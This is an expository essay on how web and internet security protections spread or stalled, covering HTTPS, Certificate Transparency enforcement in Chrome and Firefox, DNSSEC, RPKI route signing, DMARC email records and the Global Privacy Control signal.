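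Chrome later marked every HTTP page "Not secure". Browsers had previously highlighted HTTPS pages instead, and some users mistook the highlighting for a sign that the site was honest. Aas and colleagues credit the spread of HTTPS with making this change possible, since a warning that appeared on most pages would soon have lost its meaning.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the operating system. The share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has barely risen since.

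These percentages are shares of page loads, and the share of websites using HTTPS can be quite different because a few very large sites account for much of the browsing. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, but half of the top websites still used HTTP by default and most little-visited sites didn't support HTTPS at all.

Small browsing habits affect the share of page loads that use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and open the same nine HTTP results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to the results page after each visit and reloads it, so the share is 50%, although both saw the same pages in the same order. Such habits make small differences between groups of users hard to interpret, but they could hardly explain a rise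 from 30–45% to 95–99%.

### Asking before opening an HTTP page

Thompson and colleagues wanted to deal with the last few per cent because an attacker needs only one insecure page load. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No certificate authority can confirm who owns an address like 192.168.0.1, because millions of separate networks use the same one. Excluding private addresses raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to over 99% on Android and Mac.

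Some public sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to a secure page. The redirect happened too quickly for visitors to see the "Not secure" label, so the owners had little reason to fix it. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many had not given the change any attention, though it was not especially hard.

The Chrome team planned to make the browser ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. Users had been able to turn on this setting since 2022. In a trial that turned it on by default for a small percentage of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week. The team planned to turn it on by default in April 2026 for over a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and for everyone in October 2026 with Chrome 154.

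Chrome 154 reached stable release on 22 September 2026 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 154*), slightly earlier than planned. It turned the warning on by default (窓の杜, *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*, 2026). By 21 October, the warning had reached all users (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026).

DeBlasio and colleagues say the label was not enough because users overlook it and it appears only after the insecure connection has exposed their data. But they considered it the strongest warning a browser could give while HTTP was common without spoiling the experience of browsing. In 2015, asking users before loading each insecure page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads.

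In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop Chrome users see no warning and less than 1% see three or more, according to early Google data quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Chrome asks for permission once per insecure site, and again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. Private addresses are exempt. Google said no other browser had yet made such a prompt the default for all users.

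Near-universal HTTPS also lets browser makers set conditions for certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives certificate authorities and websites just over three months to stop relying on P-256, a common type of signing key. The change is part of a move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. From 15 March 2027, Google intends Chrome to show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority's P-256 key. This deadline would be much harder to meet if most administrators still replaced their certificates by hand once a year.

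### Which causes made the difference?

Aas and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt, which most of them helped to build, with significant growth in HTTPS. The evidence is strong for small sites, since most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS. It is weaker for popular sites, because 75% of those that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt had previously used HTTPS with another certificate authority.

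The paper also tracks the certificates of about 141,000 of these long-popular sites. The number without HTTPS fell by nearly 42,000, from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019. By then, about 30,000 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. If three-quarters of these already had HTTPS, only about 7,600 were new to it, or less than a fifth of the drop. This estimate is uncertain because the paper's text gives the number of long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt as 94,000, about three times the number in its chart.

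Chrome's figures depend mainly on popular sites. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates protected less than 4% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. That figure isn't directly comparable with page loads, because a single page can open many connections. Still, the share of page loads over HTTPS would probably have risen a good deal without Let's Encrypt, while the number of small sites with HTTPS would have grown much more slowly.

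Cost may still have mattered to popular sites. The five large certificate authorities' average list price rose from $178 in 2015 to about $185 in 2019, but a site may get a certificate from its hosting company without paying the list price. It is also hard to separate the effect of free certificates from the effect of hosting companies turning on HTTPS by default, because they could do that for all their customers only once certificates were free and automatic.

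The timing is some evidence that browser warnings sped up the move to HTTPS. Between January 2016 and February 2017, the number of tracked sites without HTTPS fell by about 600 a month. Over the next eleven months, after Firefox and Chrome had begun warning about passwords on HTTP pages, it fell by about 1,700 a month. But the number of tracked sites using Let's Encrypt more than doubled in those eleven months, so cheaper certificates could explain part of the faster decline. The warnings also applied to HTTP sites everywhere at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

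Neither cause explains the earliest part of the decline. In the second half of 2015, the number of tracked sites without HTTPS was already falling by roughly 1,000 or more a month. Let's Encrypt had reached only 330 of them by January 2016, and the password warnings didn't begin until a year later. The search ranking signal might have contributed, but Felt and colleagues say only that it encourages adoption "in theory" and do not estimate its effect.

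Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US mass surveillance are another possible cause. Felt and colleagues write that many large websites moved to HTTPS after surveillance and tampering came to public attention. This is plausible and would help explain why popular sites moved before Let's Encrypt had much reach. But their Chrome data begin in July 2014 and their Firefox data a year later, so the growth can't be compared with an earlier trend. An earlier study they cite found that the number of top-million sites with certificates had already grown by 23% between 2012 and 2013. The disclosures also can't explain why Let's Encrypt began, since both founding groups were already at work when the disclosures appeared in June 2013. The publicity may have helped it find sponsors in 2014, though.

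## How did Certificate Transparency become compulsory without breaking the web?

Browsers usually trust a certificate authority to issue certificates for any website, so one careless authority can endanger every site. In 2011, a widely trusted authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the connections of internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting that authority, but nobody had a complete record of the certificates that the remaining authorities had issued.

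Certificate Transparency, first standardised in 2013, records issued certificates in public logs. The logs had the same starting problem as signed email. Someone who obtains a false certificate wants to keep it out of the logs, and can unless browsers reject unlogged certificates. But few certificates were logged at first, so a browser that rejected unlogged ones would have blocked much of the secure web. An authority that logged its certificates early gained little and exposed its own mistakes.

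### From the authority to the browser

Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes how an authority logs a certificate and how a browser checks it. Domain owners then watch the logs:

1. The authority drafts the certificate and sends the draft, called a precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt.
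3. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
4. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate has valid timestamps from enough logs on the browser's approved list. If it doesn't, the browser shows an error page.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates that the owners never requested.
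6. An owner who finds one asks the authority to cancel it. If the authority has misbehaved, browser makers can stop trusting it.

The system detects false certificates but doesn't prevent them, so a false certificate that appears in the logs still works until somebody notices it.

The browser doesn't contact the logs during its check, which keeps the check fast. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) reports a median time of 1.1 milliseconds in September 2018. But the browser therefore accepts a log's timestamp as a promise to publish the certificate, without confirming that the log did so. To hide a false certificate, an attacker would need timestamps from several logs that all then failed to publish it.

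Chrome therefore requires timestamps from more than one operator. In 2018 it required between two and five, including one from a Google log and one from another operator's log. Chrome later dropped the requirement for a Google log, as Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* reports. When the timestamps are inside the certificate, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate lasts, and they must come from at least two operators.

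### Chrome's stages

Chrome first applied its logging rules to extended-validation certificates, which authorities issue after extra checks on the organisation behind a site. Chrome displayed the organisation's legal name beside the web address of such sites. From early 2015, it displayed the name only if the certificate met the rules. Sites whose certificates failed still opened normally, but without the name.

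Google had announced this plan in September 2013. Stark and colleagues found that most authorities began adding timestamps to these certificates only in the month before the January 2015 deadline, so more than a year's notice had little effect by itself.

Google gave Chrome a list of existing certificates that were already in the logs but had no timestamps inside them, so that Chrome would still show the organisation's name for them. At first, the list preserved the name on more than 70% of connections that used extended-validation certificates. A year later the figure was about 7%, and Google removed the list in June 2017. The share of extended-validation connections that lost the name never exceeded 4%.

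The penalty was mild, and earlier research suggests that users may not notice when the name is missing. The penalty probably worked because authorities sold these certificates partly for their special display. A few authorities ignored the rule anyway. Verizon's Cybertrust business issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and all but six had no timestamps inside them.

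The next stage applied to authorities that had issued certificates improperly. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes the main case. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without the owners' knowledge. Google's staff then found more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

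Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. This mandate applied to only one authority, which was in a poor position to object. The case also showed that incomplete logs were already useful, since they had revealed certificates that Symantec missed in its own investigation.

When Chrome started enforcing the Symantec rule in autumn 2016, several popular websites failed the check. Symantec had offered customers an option to hide full domain names in the logs, which it intended for internal sites, and some large public sites had selected it by accident. Chrome rejected the resulting timestamps. These failures fell from 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in early September to 0.3% by mid-October. Stark and colleagues point out that the disruption could have been much larger if Chrome had started enforcing the rule for several authorities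 at once.

In October 2016, *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) extended the plan to all publicly trusted certificates issued from October 2017. Sleevi gave objectors three months to describe needs that the system did not meet. Organisations that wanted to keep the names of internal sites out of public logs could use a private authority, or set Chrome on their own computers to skip the check for particular addresses.

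Sleevi also invited authorities to volunteer for enforcement before the deadline. If a volunteer later made a mistake, browser makers could use its complete logs to see how far the mistake extended, and might be able to impose a narrower penalty. This benefit was of little use to an authority that expected to make no mistakes.

Six months later, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) moved the deadline to April 2018. The main reason was that other browser makers were developing their own support, and Sleevi wanted a system that would also protect their users. The delay also gave log operators time to make their logs more robust, and companies time to prepare their internal systems. The Chrome team had meanwhile held a two-day conference with 55 people from certificate authorities, log operators, browser makers and other groups.

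From September 2017, site operators could instruct Chrome to reject any unlogged certificate for their domain. This suited operators whose sites were likely targets and who did not want to wait for the general rule.

The general rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began enforcing it on 24 July with version 68. The rule affected some internal US government sites because their certificates led back to a federal authority it covered. A government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, told agencies to switch off the check for those sites.

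Certificates issued before the cut-off were exempt and continued to work, and their number fell as they expired. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that this exemption weakened security, because a dishonest authority could avoid logging a new certificate by backdating it.

### How many sites complied?

Stark and colleagues used statistics from Chrome users who had not opted out of sharing them, detailed error reports from users who had opted in, records from Google's web crawler for three lists of websites, and 75 discussions of logging errors on Chrome's help forum. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare. Both companies had invested heavily in Certificate Transparency, but few outsiders could have obtained comparable data on Chrome's users.

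In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of HTTPS connections in Chrome complied with the logging rules. Only 15% of connections were required to, so about three-quarters of the compliant connections came from sites that had no obligation yet.

The crawler records help explain why. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, as ranked by the company Alexa, 73% supported HTTPS, and 54% of those complied with the logging rules. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for site owners, accounted for 42.4% of the compliant sites. It logged all the certificates it served, although no browser required this for most of them. Symantec's certificates accounted for 26.8% and extended-validation certificates for 13.4%, with some overlap. Another 10.3% used GlobalSign, an authority that had started adding timestamps to all its certificates in autumn 2017 because of the coming deadline.

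Stark and colleagues drew these categories from the certificates and did not ask anyone why they had adopted the system, so a site with a Symantec certificate might have complied without the requirement. But the growth in compliance also roughly followed Chrome's deadlines. Compliance grew slowly while only extended-validation certificates were covered, rose around the time of the Symantec rule, levelled off in 2017 and rose again before the general deadline.

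By the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required compliance on 42.6% of HTTPS connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The failures were roughly one in 500 of all HTTPS connections. Users probably didn't notice many of them, because some connections only load a tracking image.

Other failures blocked whole pages. Logging failures rose from 0.02% of certificate errors on main pages in February to 3.4% in September. Of the ten sites that caused the most logging errors in September, eight belonged to governments and one was a company login page. None of the ten had timestamps, because their certificate authorities had not yet implemented logging.

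Users who saw a logging warning continued to the site 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all certificate warnings that Chrome lets users bypass and about 5% for phishing or malware warnings. Stark and colleagues don't know why users ignored logging warnings so often. If these warnings had been common, people might have learned to click through every certificate warning, which would have weakened HTTPS as well.

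### Why most site owners did nothing

Most website owners could ignore the change, because their certificate authority added the timestamps and they installed the certificate as before. A large company such as Cloudflare could also log certificates for all its customers and send the timestamps separately, without waiting for the authorities. Nearly half the timestamps that Chrome received in February 2018 arrived this way, although few individual site owners had set it up.

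Stark and colleagues contrast Certificate Transparency with HTTP Public Key Pinning, which defended against the same kind of attack. Pinning let site owners specify which keys browsers should accept for their domains, but each owner had to set it up, which was notoriously hard to do correctly. Very few sites adopted it, and Google decided in 2017 to remove it from Chrome.

This comparison supports the view that adoption is easier when fewer parties must act. But Chrome never required sites to use pinning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer parties. The slow response to the 2013 announcement suggests that even a small group of certificate authorities needed a deadline.

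Logging also created a new way for sites to break. If Chrome stopped trusting a log, some certificates that relied on it would fail, and their owners might never have heard of Certificate Transparency. In February 2018, 458 of the top 10,000 sites, or 12% of the compliant sites on that list, would have needed new certificates or timestamps if Chrome had disqualified one pair of logs, run by Google and Symantec.

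Google limited this risk by matching the penalty to the failure. It could freeze a log with a minor operational problem, so that old timestamps remained valid but new ones were not accepted. In 2017, after an Amazon outage, a log run by the company Venafi showed two inconsistent versions of its records. An outside researcher's monitoring software quickly detected the inconsistency. Google disqualified the log from the date of the fault onwards, which affected an estimated 2,000 certificates at most.

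### The risk of enforcing first

If a browser rejects a certificate that its competitors accept, users may think the browser is broken. In 14 of the 75 help-forum discussions, users said that a blocked site worked in another browser, or that they would stop using Chrome for some or all sites. One had downloaded a rival browser, "which im starting to like". Many of the posts were about a bug that made out-of-date versions of Chrome show logging errors on sites that weren't at fault. We can't tell from these posts how many users Chrome lost.

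Switching browsers also undermines the protection, because a user who sees Chrome's warning about an attacker's unlogged certificate may open the same page in a browser that accepts it. The benefit of enforcement in one browser therefore depends partly on whether the others enforce the requirement too.

Chrome was in a good position to go first. It had more than two billion installations, so certificate authorities needed their certificates to work in it, and Google ran some of the logs. Authorities could more easily have ignored a small browser's rule and left its users to switch browsers. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread so widely without large sponsors.

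Apple announced that Safari would require logging for certificates issued after October 2018. Mozilla took much longer. By the time of the 2019 study, a performance problem had kept Firefox's experimental version switched off for more than a year, and some Mozilla developers questioned whether the security benefit justified the work.

Firefox began requiring certificates to be logged on desktop computers with version 135 in February 2025, more than six years after Chrome. By then the risk of breaking sites was small. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told site owners that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox. Mozilla took its list of approved logs from Google, so log operators did not have to apply separately to Mozilla.

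By waiting, Mozilla avoided most of the trouble of going first. Firefox users still benefited from the public logs in the meantime, because the logs exposed careless certificate authorities to everyone. But until version 135, an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users. When asked about an earlier Mozilla critic of the system, Keeler described Mozilla's position as "CT: Still Useful", but did not dispute that the design was complicated for the relatively weak security it provided.

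### Who keeps the logs running?

The logs have to grow with the web. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's original logs at nearly $1 million a year. Each log covers certificates that expire within a six-month period and takes up 7 to 10 terabytes. Outsiders who tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded it, and limits on their requests slowed the detection of false certificates.

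Several important logs also missed the deadline for adding a certificate after signing its timestamp, which can cost a log its approved status.

In 2023, the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a newer design that stores the log as plain files of up to 256 entries each. Ordinary file storage can serve these files cheaply, so the log no longer needs a large database. The log also adds each certificate before it returns the timestamp, so it can't miss a deadline for adding the certificate later. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025 and planned to shut them down in February 2026.

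Certificate authorities submit to the new logs exactly as they did to the old ones, but monitoring services need new software to read the new logs. Ayer contrasts this with RFC 9162, an earlier planned replacement that nobody adopted, partly because it was incompatible with everything already in use.

Google again introduced the change in stages. DeBlasio explained that Chrome would accept timestamps from the new logs starting in March 2025, provided that each certificate also had one from an old-style log (*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, 2025). In November, DeBlasio reported that three operators now had approved logs of the new type, and also proposed dropping the condition (*Discussion*, 2025). Chrome's current policy no longer includes it, but Apple's still did in April 2026.

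The transition still caused errors. In December 2025, Ayer, whose company monitors the logs, found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used new logs that Apple or Google had not yet marked as ready. One authority left out a field that the new logs fill in, which made the timestamps invalid. By the time Ayer published the list, a week after his first public warning, only five had fixed their systems. Google was partly at fault, because a manual error had delayed approval of its own new logs by 40 days.

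In 2026, the operators of approved logs included Google, Cloudflare, the certificate authorities DigiCert, Sectigo, TrustAsia and Let's Encrypt, and the smaller firms Geomys and IPng Networks. Google expects each log to be available 99% of the time (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). By March 2026 it had rejected Cloudflare's new-style logs for the time being because of intermittent outages, as a Cloudflare engineer explained in reply to Vasily (2026), *Static CT Logs*.

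The work is also unevenly shared. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) used certificate data to show that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly across the available logs. Other authorities mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Habit seems to be part of the reason. Sectigo's representative replied that it had always used a fixed list of logs, set by hand. Google's authority was still using software written for the old rule that required a Google log.

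Browser makers depend on these operators to set up new logs regularly, but have few ways to make them do it on time. In December 2025, a participant in Google's Certificate Transparency forum asked when Apple would add DigiCert's 2027 logs to its list. Bailey Basile of Apple replied that Apple had to beg for new logs every autumn. Basile was tired of announcing each year, "URGENT: The Internet is about to break" (discussion under DeBlasio, 2025, *Call for 2027 Log Shards*).

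Google has since given authorities more of the responsibility for logging. Until 2026, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Google's rules for authorities, although the certificate wouldn't work in Chrome. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to send every precertificate to at least one approved log before issuing the certificate. The policy also recommends, but doesn't require, that they support the log system.

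A planned successor would build logging into the certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a design in which an authority signs one hash covering a very large batch of certificates, and each site presents a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. An authority could not issue a certificate without including it in the public record, so logging would not be a separate step to enforce.

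Google intends to let existing log operators go first, in early 2027, if they had an approved log before February 2026. It says they have shown they can run such a service reliably. Google is also considering whether future authorities should first have to prove themselves by helping to check and copy the public record. That would give companies a commercial reason to do maintenance work that now depends largely on goodwill.

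## Why did other internet protections stall or take decades?

Browser makers drove much of the growth of HTTPS and Certificate Transparency because they could refuse websites and certificates that broke their rules. Engineers also designed protections for the internet's domain name system, routing, email and user privacy. Most of these had no gatekeeper, or had one that required very little, and they have taken much longer to spread.

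### Signed domain names

DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. To check an address, a computer starts with one public key for the top of the directory, uses it to verify the key for .com, uses that to verify the key for example.com, and uses that to verify the address. This computer is usually a resolver, which looks up names for many users, such as all of an internet provider's customers.

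A domain owner who signs records with DNSSEC protects only visitors whose resolvers check the signatures, and those resolvers protect their users only on signed domains. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter thought three remedies together would overcome this problem: the US government was moving towards requiring DNSSEC at some federal agencies, it was funding free software, and designers could bundle DNSSEC with other uses of domain records. They expected widespread adoption "by those who would benefit from it", but left open how long it would take.

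By 2025, resolvers checked signatures for 36% of users' lookups, but owners had signed only 7% of domains, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The industry site CircleID attributes the higher figure mostly to internet providers' choice of resolver and the lower one to domain owners' decisions. In *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World*, Osterweil (2026) counted about 795,000 more signed domains in February 2026 than in October 2025. That increase is roughly 0.2% of all domains, so at this pace the signed share would rise by about one percentage point every two years.

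All three remedies had weaknesses. The mandate covered only government agencies, which hold a small share of all domains. The subsidy paid for software, but APNIC says that growth is still slow even though today's tools are far better than the early ones. The bundle included two additions, SPF and DKIM, that help against forged email whether or not a domain uses DNSSEC, so owners could adopt them and skip DNSSEC. Another proposed addition, a record requiring browsers to use HTTPS, had little value without DNSSEC and so couldn't help much until browsers checked signatures.

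Signing also creates a new way for a domain to go offline. The owner has to pass a fingerprint of the domain's key to the registry that runs its ending, such as .com, often by hand and through another company, and repeat this whenever the key changes. If something goes wrong, resolvers that check signatures reject the domain's records as forgeries, and their users can't reach the site until the faulty entry expires. This risk grows as more resolvers check signatures, which partly offsets the network effect.

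Automation could remove most of this work, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. The domain's operator publishes a signed request, and the registry reads it and updates its own entry. This already works for several country endings, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se. Signing rates tend to be high in these countries, though their registries may have automated because they already cared about DNSSEC. Registries for general endings such as .com, which alone accounts for 42% of all domains, need approval to automate from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. The guidelines meant to ease that approval came out only in 2026, two decades after Ozment and Schechter's prediction.

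Some internet providers have stopped checking domain signatures. APNIC (2025) listed Altibox in Norway and Telkom Internet in South Africa among them, and noted that some providers don't see a clear case for checking. With 7% of domains signed, a provider that checks gets complaints about broken domains but protects only a small part of its customers' browsing. HTTPS has probably weakened the case further, because if a forged address leads someone to the wrong server, that server normally lacks a valid certificate for the site and the browser shows an error.

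DANE builds on DNSSEC. For email, it lets a domain owner publish a signed record of how to recognise the domain's mail server, so that an attacker can't trick other servers into sending mail unencrypted. Both the sending and receiving sides need DNSSEC for this to work. According to DMARCguard's *What is DANE*, a survey by Viktor Dukhovni counted about 3.95 million mail domains with DANE, around 1% of all domains.

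Hosting companies account for much of that number. According to SIDN's *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down*, the host One.com had 1.2 million of the 2.8 million domains using DANE in 2021. Hardly any popular domains use it. DMARCguard, which sells email security, found only 30 working DANE records for mail among 5.5 million popular domains. That count may be too low, since an academic scan it cites found DANE records on 0.1% of a similar list.

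### IPsec and the problem of finding a stranger's key

IPsec can protect any traffic between two computers, but each first needs a way to recognise the other's key. This is easy inside a company, because the IT department gives staff software that already contains the keys for one company server. Strangers have no shared IT department to distribute keys, so the success of IPsec in private networks did not reduce the main obstacle to using it elsewhere.

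Including IPsec in the design of IPv6, the newer version of the internet's basic protocol, didn't solve this either. In 2006 the US Department of Defense was working to deploy both by 2008. Bundling puts IPsec on more computers, but their owners still have to exchange keys.

Encrypted email ran into similar trouble. Hallam-Baker (2007), in *Security Protocol Failures*, points out that Outlook, Thunderbird and other mail programs had supported the S/MIME encryption standard for almost a decade, yet few people used it. He partly blames the lack of a way to find another person's key, but also argues that such systems never met users' real needs. Most people cared more about convenience than about stopping a mail administrator from reading their messages.

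If he is right, encrypted email might have stalled even if everyone had adopted it on the same day. In the worked example, this would mean the benefit stays below the cost even at full adoption, so there is no tipping point. People can easily mistake such a product for one that only needs more early adopters.

Hallam-Baker also differs from Ozment and Schechter on why SSH, the tool for controlling distant computers, succeeded. He credits functions unrelated to security, especially the ability to display programs running on another machine, but his explanation is compatible with theirs.

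### Signing routes and checking them

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks detect false route announcements. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce routes to it. Other networks can check announcements against these records, a process called route-origin validation, and reject any announcements that conflict.

Origin validation checks only where a route ends, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network. BGPsec, a standard that signs the whole path, is still essentially undeployed after nine years, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). The full-path security that Gill and colleagues simulated needs an unbroken chain of adopters, whereas a single carrier that rejects false origins protects its own customers immediately.

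The internet's standards body approved RPKI in 2012, and signing grew slowly at first. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that the signed share of address space had grown 2.5 to 3 times since 2019. In May 2024, signed routes became the majority of routes using IPv4, the older and more common type of address. By February 2026, the share was 60.3%, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

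China then signed most of its routes in under four months. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of signed routes there rose from 4% in April 2026 to 81% in July, after the national registry began publishing records for the big carriers. One record grew from 69 authorisations to almost 20,000.

Signing became more worthwhile because large carriers had begun to reject conflicting routes. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) found that all but one of the largest carriers were doing so by April 2024. An address holder that signs now gets protection from carriers with which it has no contract. Gouda and colleagues also credit better tools at the regional registries and easier requirements for some older American addresses. Some cloud companies require customers to sign, and governments have pressed for adoption too. It's hard to say how much each contributed.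 The signed share rose at a nearly constant rate in the four years before May 2024, which doesn't point to any single event as the cause.

Checking is much less common than signing. In February 2026, only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were behind a network that rejected false origins. *RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21,827 networks by publishing a record that made the researchers' own test route look false. The researchers showed the record to one checking server at a time and watched which networks lost contact with them. Only 2,942 networks (13%) were protected, and 1,127 of those did their own checking. The others relied on a larger provider. For example, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment because Comcast was filtering for all of them.

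APNIC explains that operators sign first because they see little risk in it, whereas a network that checks might drop a customer's legitimate traffic because of someone else's error. Signing also carries some risk. Kentik reports that North Korea temporarily lost its small internet connection because of a mistake in its own records. In January 2024, a hacker got into the Spanish carrier Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and altered the records so that genuine routes looked false. At least one of those routes then reached less than 20% of the networks that usually received it. The attack worked only because so many carriers reject routes that look false.

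Their filtering has reduced the problem without ending it. Of the measurement points Madory used, the average number receiving a conflicting route fell from 82.5 at the start of 2022 to 62.5 by April 2024. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) sent test traffic to addresses that more than one network was announcing, and found that the share heading towards an unauthorised network fell from 17.9% to 14.0% during the study.

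A minority of relying parties check signatures in both DNSSEC, which covers domains, and RPKI, which covers routes. Yet most routes are signed and most domains are not. Signing a route is simpler for many holders, and a few large organisations hold a great many addresses. Gouda and colleagues calculated that ten organisations could raise the signed share of IPv4 routes by 7%, and China's registry has since had an even larger effect in its region. For domains, so few decisions could have a comparable effect only if registries or hosting companies signed automatically.

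### Email records that block nothing

Email has three related protections against forged senders. With SPF, a domain owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the domain publishes the key for checking the signature. With DMARC, the owner publishes a policy on whether to deliver failing messages anyway, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Hu and colleagues asked email administrators about these protocols in 2017.

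In 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC record from bulk senders, such as companies that send newsletters. They could enforce this because they provide a large share of the world's inboxes. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) tracks the records of the million most popular domains every day. It reports a clear step up in the number of domains publishing a DMARC record after the rules, but gives no figure for the increase.

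On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of these domains published a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of the records set a policy of quarantining or rejecting all mail that failed the check. About 243,000 domains therefore lacked full enforcement, and Berezin says that most published records set a policy of no action. Over 90,000 domains used the same minimal record, differing at most by an optional semicolon. That record blocks no mail and doesn't request reports of forged mail, although getting those reports is the usual reason for starting with a weak policy.

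A broader scan in DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found DMARC records on 30.4% of 5.5 million domains and an enforced policy on 12.8%. Including less popular domains lowers both figures, but many domains still publish a record without enforcing a policy.

The rules required owners to publish a record, and a very large number did only that. This was sensible given the incentives. A policy that does nothing takes one line of text and meets Google's and Yahoo's requirements, while a blocking policy could cause receivers to reject the owner's own invoices or newsletters if a forgotten service sends them without the right signature.

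The enforced share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before Berezin's count. New domains with weak policies could have lowered the share without any owners abandoning enforcement, but there is no sign that publishing a policy by itself leads to enforcement.

A stricter demand would now reach more domains than a decade ago. The share of popular mail-receiving domains that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google and Microsoft together receive mail for 38.6% of these domains. If both refused unauthenticated mail, most senders would have to comply, but mistakes at either company would also affect much of the world's email.

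### Two privacy signals and one law

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) are technically almost identical. In both, the browser adds a short signal to each request for a page. The Do Not Track signal is a request not to track the user, and the GPC signal is a request not to sell or share the user's personal data.

A privacy signal such as Do Not Track helps no one unless websites obey it, and obeying can cost them advertising income. California law only required sites to disclose whether they complied with Do Not Track, and few chose to comply (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*). An earlier system called P3P, which let sites publish their privacy policies in a browser-readable form, also lacked enforcement. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the failure of both systems to this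 lack of enforcement.

GPC appeared in 2020, after California had given its residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data. Businesses above certain thresholds, such as selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 Californians a year, must treat the signal as a valid opt-out request. At least eleven other states have similar rules, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that California's penalties in cases involving GPC include $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and $2.75 million from Disney in February 2026.

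The best evidence that legal force mattered comes from the weeks around 1 January 2023, when amendments to the California law took effect. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined the 25,000 most popular websites and found that the number honouring GPC rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, and to 814 by November 2023. The amendments also let sites that honoured the signal remove their opt-out links, but most of the sites that removed their links then offered no way to opt out.

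Compliance has remained partial. Hausladen and colleagues found that, between December 2023 and April 2024, about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data recorded the user's choice in one of four standard forms. Of those, 43–45% opted users out when they received the signal, so only around 15% of all the sites that seemed to sell or share data gave outsiders evidence that they obeyed it.

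Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 websites from California addresses in late 2025. About 47% of the sites that used either of the advertising industry's two main formats correctly recorded a GPC opt-out. This was a large improvement on the 15% that Hausladen and colleagues had found for the newer format in April 2024.

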